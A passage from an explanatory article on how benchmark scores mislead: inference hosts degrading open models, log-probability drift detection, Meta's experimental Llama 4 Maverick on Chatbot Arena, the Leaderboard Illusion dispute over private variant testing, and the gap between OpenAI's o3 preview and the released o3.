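The two columns are a small example of a moving baseline. Eleven of the twelve hosts with a single score in both lists scored higher in the second, by 1 to 6 points. Version 1.1 corrected the answers to two of the 25 long-document questions, updated the model that grades them and repeated that test more often. Because so many scores rose together, this looks more like an effect of the changed test than eleven separate repairs, although some hosts may also have improved.

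Precision is only one source of loss, and perhaps not the main one. At the index's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that some gpt-oss-120b hosts scored 22% on the tool-calling test, against the reference's 37%, because hosts convert the model's output into tool calls differently. Some endpoints also did far less reasoning at the same requested setting. Tight limits on answer length cut off GLM-5.2, another open model, before it finished reasoning, and the hosts with the tightest limits got half the reference score or less on the academic questions. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched their reference, so a host's results with one model are a poor guide to its results with another.

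Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, found similar trouble with its own model. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks, among other things, how many of the resulting tool calls have a valid format. In November 2025, all the calls from Moonshot's own service had a valid format, but for one version of the model, only 72% of calls from Together AI and 76% from plain vLLM did. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer who ran the weights on vLLM with its standard setup found the tool calling "broken".

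Some of the official service's advantage comes from software around the model. This software corrects badly formed tool identifiers before the model reads them, and Moonshot urges hosts to add software that forces the output into a valid format. Moonshot also scores how closely a host agrees with the official service about when to call a tool. Repeated runs of the official service averaged 84% on this measure, so a host that scores 84% is as good as the official service here, and Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. Kimi's later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traces many odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings.

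### When a host's loss reverses a ranking

Suppose model A gets 72% on a test and model B gets 70% when each runs exactly as its developer intended. A tester then runs A through an outside host and B through its own developer. B will score higher than A if the host's setup turns more than 2/72, or 2.8%, of A's correct answers into wrong ones.

The last column also accounts for chance, using the standard-error formula for a gap between two models and assuming a test of 1,000 questions with independent errors.

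| Share of A's accuracy the host preserves | A's expected score | A's expected lead | Chance that A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.0 | +2.0 | 84% |
| 98% | 70.6 | +0.6 | 61% |
| 97% | 69.8 | −0.2 | 47% |
| 93% | 67.0 | −3.0 | 7% |

At 97% the ranking is roughly a coin toss, and at 93% B almost always wins. Seven of the fifteen gpt-oss-120b hosts on the November list were at 97% or below. That index deliberately favours questions on which hosts differ, so losses on an ordinary test may be smaller, but they can still be substantial. Durner, a software blogger, cites an Artificial Analysis result in which gpt-oss-120b running on Amazon scored 6.3 percentage points below the leading hosts on a graduate-level science test. That gap is three times the lead in this example.

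Using one host for both models helps only if it affects their scores similarly. If each model kept 97% of its score, the results would be 69.8 and 67.9, and A would still lead. The different results for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro show why a tester can't assume this. It is safer to run both models from downloaded weights with published settings, or at least to check each endpoint against such a run first.

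### Detecting a change from a single token

Hosts keep changing their software, so an endpoint needs repeated checks, but running a benchmark every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a much cheaper check that uses *log-probabilities*. These are the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some services return along with the reply. They contain far more information than the one token that the model drew.

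The method works like this:

1. Send the single letter "x", request one token of reply, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Repeat this, say, ten times.
2. Do the same later, or at another host.
3. Average each token's log-probability within each batch. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences. The result is the statistic *S*.
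5. Pool all twenty replies, split them at random into two tens many times over, and count how often the random split gives an *S* at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

The averaging is necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, depending on which other requests the server is handling and which chip runs it.

Suppose the average log-probabilities of three tokens change from −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 to −0.25, −1.80 and −3.75. The differences are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25, so their mean, *S*, is 0.20. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an *S* of at least 0.20, the p-value is 0.004, and the tester concludes that something changed. The top token's probability has fallen from 82% to 78%. A tester who saw only the sampled tokens would need about 1,600 replies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

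Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two older ones on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The accuracy column gives the chance that a method assigns a higher statistic to an altered model than to an unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing. The costs assume one round of sampling per hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
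| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The new method could detect a single step of further training or the removal of about one weight in a thousand. It was more accurate than the algebra questions, but the difference is within the margin of error, so its clear advantage over them is its lower price. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a light form of retraining that alters the weights very little.

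Monitoring cost 14 cents a year, so Chauvin and colleagues could check 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. Even with a high alarm threshold, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nobody confirmed the suspected changes. When asked, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

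The method needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace, supplied them. It is also poor at catching a fault that affects few requests. If Claude had returned log-probabilities in mid-August 2025, when 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, an outsider sending one request an hour would have hit a wrong server on only about one day in six. Even then, averaging the day's 24 replies might have hidden the single odd one.

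An alarm means the probabilities moved, but it doesn't show whether the provider altered the weights, the system prompt or the chips, or whether the answers got better or worse. Azure's repair of gpt-oss-120b could set off the same alarm as a new fault. In one of the 37 cases, though, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in how the host converts tokens to text. Finding out whether a change did harm requires scored tests from before and after it, and it is too late to run the earlier test once the alarm sounds.

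## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the score that made the news belonged to a different model, which Meta had not released. The score came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The site's operator was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena.

### From votes to ratings

Visitors to the Arena write their own questions, so there is no fixed set. The platform picks the two models that answer each question, and Chen and colleagues note that the platform changes how often each model appears as others join and leave. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents.

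The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for rating players from the results of their games. It gives each AI model *i* a single strength, βᵢ, and predicts how often visitors will prefer it to model *j*:

**P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))**

Software then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the operator can choose the scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of the site, gives the conversion as 1000 + (400/ln 10) × β. On this scale, a model with a 10-point lead should win 51.4% of votes that pick a winner. A model with a 50-point lead should win 57%, and one with a 100-point lead 64%.

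The method also compares models that have never been matched directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76% of the time.

Chance affects every rating. For a model with *n* votes against opponents of about its own strength, the rating's standard error is roughly 347/√*n* points. That is about 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 at 3,000.

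### Second place for one Maverick, 32nd for the other

*Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that an experimental version of Maverick reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had optimized that version for conversation, and it was different from the one people could download.

The leaderboard entry was named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that this label was correct and that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But heise found nothing telling readers that the result didn't apply to the freely available model.

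In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model, optimized for human preference. LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups and added the downloadable version to the site. By April 12 that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

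In remarks that Willison (2025) posted on May 1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top". The released model didn't have that tuning, so it ranked lower.

The second-place entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, so its rank did not apply to the version Meta released. The entry was labeled "Experimental", but readers could notice the difference only if they looked up the entry and knew what Meta had published. LMArena later said that it had always published results only for publicly available models. The second-place version was not publicly available, so either the policy or its enforcement had failed.

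A fall of 30 places can reflect a small difference in score. The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, and noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two ranks are good evidence that the Arena's voters preferred the experimental version, but they don't show how much better it was, or whether it was better at all for writing software.

### The audit of private testing

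*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared soon afterwards. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and they disclosed this. They began the study because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few match-ups.

The audit covers about 2 million match-ups and 243 public models from 42 providers. Most of the data came from LMArena's published records, its leaderboard snapshots and files it had shared with Cohere. These sources leave out models that companies test privately before a launch. To find those, Singh and colleagues ran a script on the site from January to March 2025 that collected 5,864 match-ups and prompted the models to identify themselves. The Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

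The script found 64 private models that Singh and colleagues could assign to a provider and 14 that they couldn't. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Meta had 27, all in March, the month before Llama 4 came out, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tested 27 private variants before releasing one publicly, which ranked second.

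Asking a model who made it does not always give the right answer. Several private entries that belonged to LMArena itself replied that they were ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues had to assign those by name. A few of the 64 may therefore be attributed to the wrong developer, though this would make little difference to Meta's large lead.

Singh and colleagues also concluded that LMArena had an unstated policy of letting a few preferred companies test many variants. LMArena rejects this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

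The evidence for favouritism is weaker than the evidence for the counts. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew about the option, but university groups may have had fewer models to test. However, LMArena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every provider to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Private testing was certainly common, as LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models in May 2025.

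### How much luck adds to the best of 27 scores

Private testing creates a selection gain if a developer can publish the best score and withdraw the others. Suppose a developer enters *k* equally good variants, and each one's rating is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. The chance that a single error is below *x* standard deviations is Φ(*x*), the area under the bell curve to the left of *x*. The chance that all *k* errors are below that level is Φ(*x*)ᵏ. With ten variants, this is about one half at *x* = 1.5, so the best score has an even chance of being at least 1.5*s* too high.

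The average excess is slightly larger than this midpoint. The table gives it in multiples of *s* and in Arena points, using the standard errors above.

| Equally good variants | Average excess | Points at 1,000 votes each | Points at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 25 | 14 |

Both sides of the dispute get gains of this size when they assume identical variants. LMArena simulated the case with real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case, but their approximation, √(2 ln *k*), is about a quarter too high when *k*, the number of variants, is 50. The gain also depends heavily on vote counts. Messing resampled real match-ups and found a gain of 45 points for the best of 27 when models had a median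 of only 163 votes, compared with a projected 10 points at a typical launch.

The argument was mostly about a much larger figure, the roughly 100 points that private testing added to a score in a simulation in the audit's first version. LMArena replied that the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve centred on 1200, with a variance that the researchers had picked arbitrarily, so the result reflected their choice and not anything about the Arena. That objection was sound, because the best of 20 draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the choice of standard deviation therefore determines whether the gain is 10 points or 100.

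Singh and colleagues revised the simulation so that it generates match-ups and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them. The text of their paper now reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still gives 100 points for ten. A gain of 50 points requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. At 3,000 votes, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so nearly all of the spread has to come from real differences between the variants.

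LMArena's other reply was that the lucky part of the score fades as the released model collects votes from new visitors. This is right if the released model is the one that was tested, but the launch-day headline still uses the uncorrected score. How fast the lucky part fades depends on whether LMArena keeps the old votes. Suppose the best of 27 variants has 3,000 votes and a score 13 points too high. If LMArena keeps those votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the excess falls only to about 8 points, and it takes 9,000 new votes to bring it down to about 3. If LMArena counts only the new votes, the excess disappears at once, but the margin of error is wider.

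### Picking a better model

Developers usually test variants that differ in training data or settings, rather than 27 copies of one model, and some variants really are better than others. LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the disputed simulation confused choosing a model that voters prefer, which is a legitimate use of a benchmark, with choosing a score that happened to come out high.

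We can separate them with a little algebra. Let the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of *t* points, and let *s* again be the standard deviation of the error. The winner's score is then above the family's average by √(*t*² + *s*²) times the same multiple as before. On average, a share *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²) of that excess is real and the rest is luck. The next table shows the results for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

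| True spread among variants, *t* | Winner's score above the average | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues use the spread of 20 points as an illustration and did not measure it, but the pattern holds for any numbers. When the variants differ more, testing raises the winner's score more, and luck accounts for less of the rise. Singh and colleagues call the whole rise a bias, but that seems wrong to me for the 38 points, since voters really would prefer that model.

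A company that tests 27 variants and a company that enters a single model each get one line on the leaderboard, and the first may rank higher even though its typical model is worse. This matters little to readers who only want to choose between the two released models, but it can mislead readers who use the ranking to judge which laboratory builds better models. The 38-point improvement was also measured with the Arena's voters, on the questions they ask. The Decoder quotes LMArena's view that it is good if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That holds only if the company releases the winning variant, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

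Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves in March 2025. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. They also entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena correctly objected that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. The standard error of that gap is about 15 points. But a developer can exploit such noise by publishing only the higher score, which here ranked four places above the lower one. The 38-point gap between the different variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so the variants probably do differ, but the result doesn't show how much of the gap is real.

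### Training on the Arena's questions

A company that serves its own model to the Arena sees every question the model receives, so entering more variants brings it more questions. Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of match-ups its models took part in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had 29.7%. On single days in early 2025, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of the sampled match-ups. The highest figure for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was 3.4%.

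LMArena complained that the audit put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, when LMArena's own statistics put them at 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because the 8.8% covers only models with fully open licences and leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The audit's estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

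To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. The training runs were the same length and differed only in the share of data from Arena match-ups. The researchers tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena, using GPT-4o to judge the version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

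| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell slightly. The training had made the model better at Arena-style questions without making it more knowledgeable. Repeated questions may partly explain the higher win rate, since 7.3% of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. Familiarity with a test's format can also help.

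LMArena replied that ArenaHard is different from the Arena. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation describes models in general and might not hold for one trained specifically on Arena material.

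Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent equals about 204 points. Nobody has shown that human voters would give the model a gain close to that size. The initial win rate was also low, and no version was trained on ordinary conversations from another source, though such training might have produced some of the same gain. The experiment makes it plausible that access to the data matters more than luck, which adds only 10 to 15 points at 3,000 votes.

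### Ratings of retired models

An old model on the leaderboard is a baseline for newer ones, but its rating stops updating with new votes once the site retires it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in match-ups between March 3 and April 23, 2025, although LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired. They call all 205 "silently deprecated", but some of them must be among the 47 listed, because the two numbers add up to more than 243. Fewer than 205 models therefore disappeared without notice. The site retired 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

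Retiring models doesn't distort Bradley-Terry ratings if a single strength score describes each model equally well on all questions and at all times. Arena voters have grown harsher, which needn't distort the ratings, but a change in the questions can. For example, the share of Russian questions rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had little chance to benefit from that skill.

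Singh and colleagues simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. D's rating would be 382 points below B's on the first task alone and 241 points above it on the second alone. Early match-ups mostly used the first task, and later ones shifted towards the second. When D stayed for all 2,000 match-ups, the ratings reflected both tasks. When D retired halfway, it ranked too low, and the order of the remaining models also changed because their earlier results against D still counted.

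The method also needs a chain of match-ups linking all the models. If two groups of models never meet, adding 500 points to every model in one group would not change any prediction about the recorded votes, so the votes cannot show which group is stronger. The same problem arises if one group wins every match-up against the other. In a second simulation, with seven models and too few links between them, the method put four models in the wrong order.

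Both simulations show only what can go wrong. The first uses extreme win rates, and Singh and colleagues don't show that the real Arena's network had broken apart. The more realistic danger is that only a few votes connect two parts of the network, because every comparison between models in different parts then depends on those votes.

In July 2025, LMArena began giving less weight to match-ups between models that appear often. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this corrects for unequal numbers of votes and widens the confidence intervals. The calculation still includes match-ups against retired models, which helps connect old and new models, but retired models receive no new votes.

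Arena's questions have kept changing. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into match-ups partway through. These chats have longer, harder questions and more coding. Their votes also introduced two new biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula. Models retired before March 2026 have no votes of this kind, so a comparison between one of them and a current model also spans a change in the test.

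### Private testing under the current rules

Arena still allows private testing. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the version of its policy dated April 30, 2026, lets all providers test multiple variants before a release, within the system's capacity. An unreleased model appears under an anonymous label until it has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000) or the provider withdraws it. Arena then reports the result privately. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version that appears to be newer, keeps these rules.

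Since September 2025, when a company releases a model that it tested anonymously, Arena has marked the score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. In its reply to the audit, LMArena had proposed keeping a score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current policy has no ten-model threshold, so it covers more cases, but it doesn't specify how many votes are enough or whether votes from before the release still count.

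Other rules address the Maverick problem. A company can list a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model until it can test the public version. The company has two weeks to make the model generally available. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked.

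LMArena did not adopt the two main proposals in "The Leaderboard Illusion", a fixed limit on private variants (the paper suggested three at a time) and a ban on withdrawing scores. A reader who sees a new model in first place still can't find out whether it was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

No study from 2026 has compared launch scores from before and after these changes, so their effect is unknown. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) offers a way to judge a published lead without knowing the number of variants. Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden tries a company could have made with its lead still being evidence that it has a better model than its rival.

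How much luck inflates the best variant's score depends on how alike the variants are. On a fixed test, related models tend to get the same questions wrong, so their scores rise and fall together and the top score is inflated less. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants call for as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. Arena variants collect separate votes, so their errors probably have less in common.

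Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests. The top model's lead there was 2.61 standard errors, which is convincing if its developer tried only one model. If the developer tried 27 variants, the lead is convincing only if the scores of every pair of variants correlated at 0.69 or more, or 0.85 under stricter assumptions. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers, 391 were too small to be convincing even with no hidden variants.

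Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they tried and to provide a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any results. The alternative is to choose the model with one set of data and score it with another. Arena could do this by discarding votes from before a model's release. It has restarted a count at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards, though it gave no reason in its log.

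## OpenAI's o3 as announced and as released

OpenAI used the name o3 for two different models. On December 20, 2024, it announced scores for a preview that the public couldn't use. On April 16, 2025, it released o3, which scored much lower on two of the same benchmarks. As with Llama 4, customers never got the version that earned the famous scores. The o3 case is better documented because the organisations behind the two benchmarks tested the released model and recorded many of the other changes.

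### ARC-AGI-1 scores for the two models

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the test. Fortune (2024) reports that the preview did so well that some people asked whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said it had not.

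According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the o3 preview attempted 100 hidden tasks at two levels of compute chosen by OpenAI. With 6 samples (separate attempts) per task, it scored 75.7%, used 33.5 million tokens in all, and cost about $27 a task. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored 87.5%, used 5.7 billion tokens, and cost $4,560 a task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task.

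The reported cost of these runs has also changed. OpenAI had set no price for o3 in December 2024, and ARC Prize has since recalculated the costs twice, first with o1-pro's price and then with o3-pro's, $80 per million tokens. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the 6-sample run on 400 public tasks. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for that run, apparently left over from the o1-pro calculation, since 111 million tokens at $80 per million cost about $8,900. The choice of price matters because ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit. The 6-sample run on the hidden tasks costs $2,680 at o3-pro's price, but would cost about $20,000 at the rate implied by the $66,772 figure.

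ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, seven tasks returned no result and counted as wrong. At high effort, only 37 of the 100 tasks returned a result, and 82% of those, about 30, were right, so a complete run could have scored anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize kept the high-effort score off its leaderboard because the tasks that came back first tended to be easier.

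OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could read images, was tuned for chat and products, and offered less compute per answer than the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, but did not train the released model directly on the benchmark. Those tasks are meant for training, so this broke no rule, but it may have given the preview an information advantage. ARC Prize had no version of the preview without that training to compare it with.

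### FrontierMath scores and access to the problems

FrontierMath is a collection of original, very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen of OpenAI as saying in December that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. The Decoder gives the exact score as 25.2%.

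*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own results for the released model on April 18, 2025. The released o3 scored about 10%, while the smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%. A reader who compared o4-mini with the announced o3 score would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. BusinessGhana does not accuse OpenAI of lying, because the company's December results also included a lower figure. Candid.Technology quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou, who said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, so its benchmark results might differ.

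Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that Epoch took no part in OpenAI's tests and that the gap may exist because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed more compute, or tested on different problems. OpenAI's test had 180 problems, and Epoch's had 290.

Another weakness of the announced score was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problem statements. Epoch was still finalizing that set when it wrote the disclosure, after the o3 announcement. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before the announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who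 was paying.

In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post that raised the issue, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. One commenter urged Epoch to get that in writing. OpenAI's access doesn't prove misuse, and it doesn't easily explain the lower score in April, since OpenAI still had the problems then. But outsiders couldn't check the December score against problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. Epoch later held back more material in Tier 4, an extra set of especially hard problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch keeps the other 20.

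### How much of each gap the evidence can explain

| | ARC-AGI-1 | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 75.7% or 87.5% | 25.2% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | 41% or 53% | About 10% |
| Tester | ARC Prize both times | OpenAI, then Epoch AI |
| Items | The same hidden set of 100 | 180 problems, then 290 |
| Model | Different | Different |
| Compute | Less at release | Probably less at release |

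On ARC-AGI-1 the tester and the items stayed the same, so only the model (including its training on ARC tasks) and the compute could explain the drop in score. The two preview runs give a first estimate of compute's effect. Using 172 times as much raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, compute alone could account for the drop from 75.7% to 53% only if the budget had shrunk about 20,000-fold, to an absurdly low 17 or so tokens per task.

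That seems to show the model itself was weaker, but the rate probably doesn't hold at smaller budgets. The released model gained 12 points between low and medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor test, the same step only doubled the cost. Longer reasoning may help much more than extra samples, in which case shorter reasoning could explain a large part of the fall. To separate the two causes, someone would have to run the released model with the preview's budget or the preview with the released model's. OpenAI sold neither combination, and its launch post, OpenAI (2025), now carries a notice that o3 is deprecated in the API.

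The problems in FrontierMath also changed, but even under very generous assumptions that doesn't explain the whole 15-point gap. The released o3 solved about 29 of Epoch's 290 problems. Suppose that all of the original 180 problems were still in the benchmark, that all 29 successes were among them, and that o3 would also have solved the ten problems Epoch had made public and left out of its test. Its score would then be 39 out of 180, or 22%, still below the announced 25.2%. Luck in a single run could account for the remaining few points. If the old and new problems were about equally hard, the change explains almost none of the gap, because the standard error from the choice of problems is under 4 points.

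The rest of the FrontierMath gap could come from the model, the compute or the harness, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. Epoch's token limit was probably a large factor. It was raised tenfold in November 2025, to 1 million tokens per problem, which implies that o3 was limited to about 100,000 in April. The preview had used more than three times that many on an average ARC puzzle at its cheaper setting.

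### The preview on a progress chart

Suppose someone charts OpenAI's progress on ARC-AGI-1 from GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024 and scored 5%, to o3, leaving out the models in between for simplicity. The chart looks very different depending on whether it uses the o3 that OpenAI announced or the one it released.

| Next point on the chart | Date | Score | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
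| Preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | 11.8 points |
| Preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | 10.1 points |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | 4.4 points |

Plotting the preview more than doubles the apparent speed. If the chart plots both models as o3, the line drops by at least 22 points in April, which makes it look as if OpenAI lost an ability it had four months earlier.

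The preview also makes later progress look slower. Epoch measured Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on FrontierMath in November 2025. That is a gain of 13 points in eleven months over the announced o3 score, but 28 points in seven months over Epoch's score for the released o3, though some of the larger gain may come from the larger token limit. Neither o3 score can be compared directly with current results, because Epoch corrected or removed many faulty problems in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board.

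Plotting the preview in December is reasonable on a chart of what laboratories could achieve at any cost, because ARC Prize measured those scores. But such a chart needs pre-release scores from every company, and companies publish them only when they want to. A chart of released models is easier to keep consistent, provided the budgets are also comparable.

### Scores at different token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the token budget affects scores. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and recorded how the score changed as the models used more tokens.

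On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, rose by a similar amount when the budget went from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million. But scores rose only about 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that already allows large budgets, and HealthBench, a medical test. An evaluator therefore can't apply one standard correction for compute to every test.

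The FrontierMath figure is rough. It comes from only 12 problems, the gain varied widely between models, and in half the runs the software showed the model whether each submission was right. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, which matters more for comparisons. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors.

Giving two models the same budget doesn't settle which is better, because the ranking can change with the budget. In an invented example, an old model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 32% with 10 million, while a new one scores 28% and 45%. The old model leads by 2 points at the small budget and trails by 13 at the large one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against budget and comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. More attempts don't help forever,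 though. After running GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, Epoch AI concluded that another 100 tries would not reveal many more problems it could solve.

### Budgets and harnesses in 2026 launch scores

ARC Prize made efficiency a required part of its reports because of the o3 preview, and its reports have since become much more detailed. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores with costs for one model, at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra's best score was 62.7%, for $26,098. In a harness that used OpenAI's own features for keeping earlier reasoning, Astra reached 99.9% for $18,817. Because the cheaper run scored higher, a reported score needs to be accompanied by both its cost and the harness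 used.

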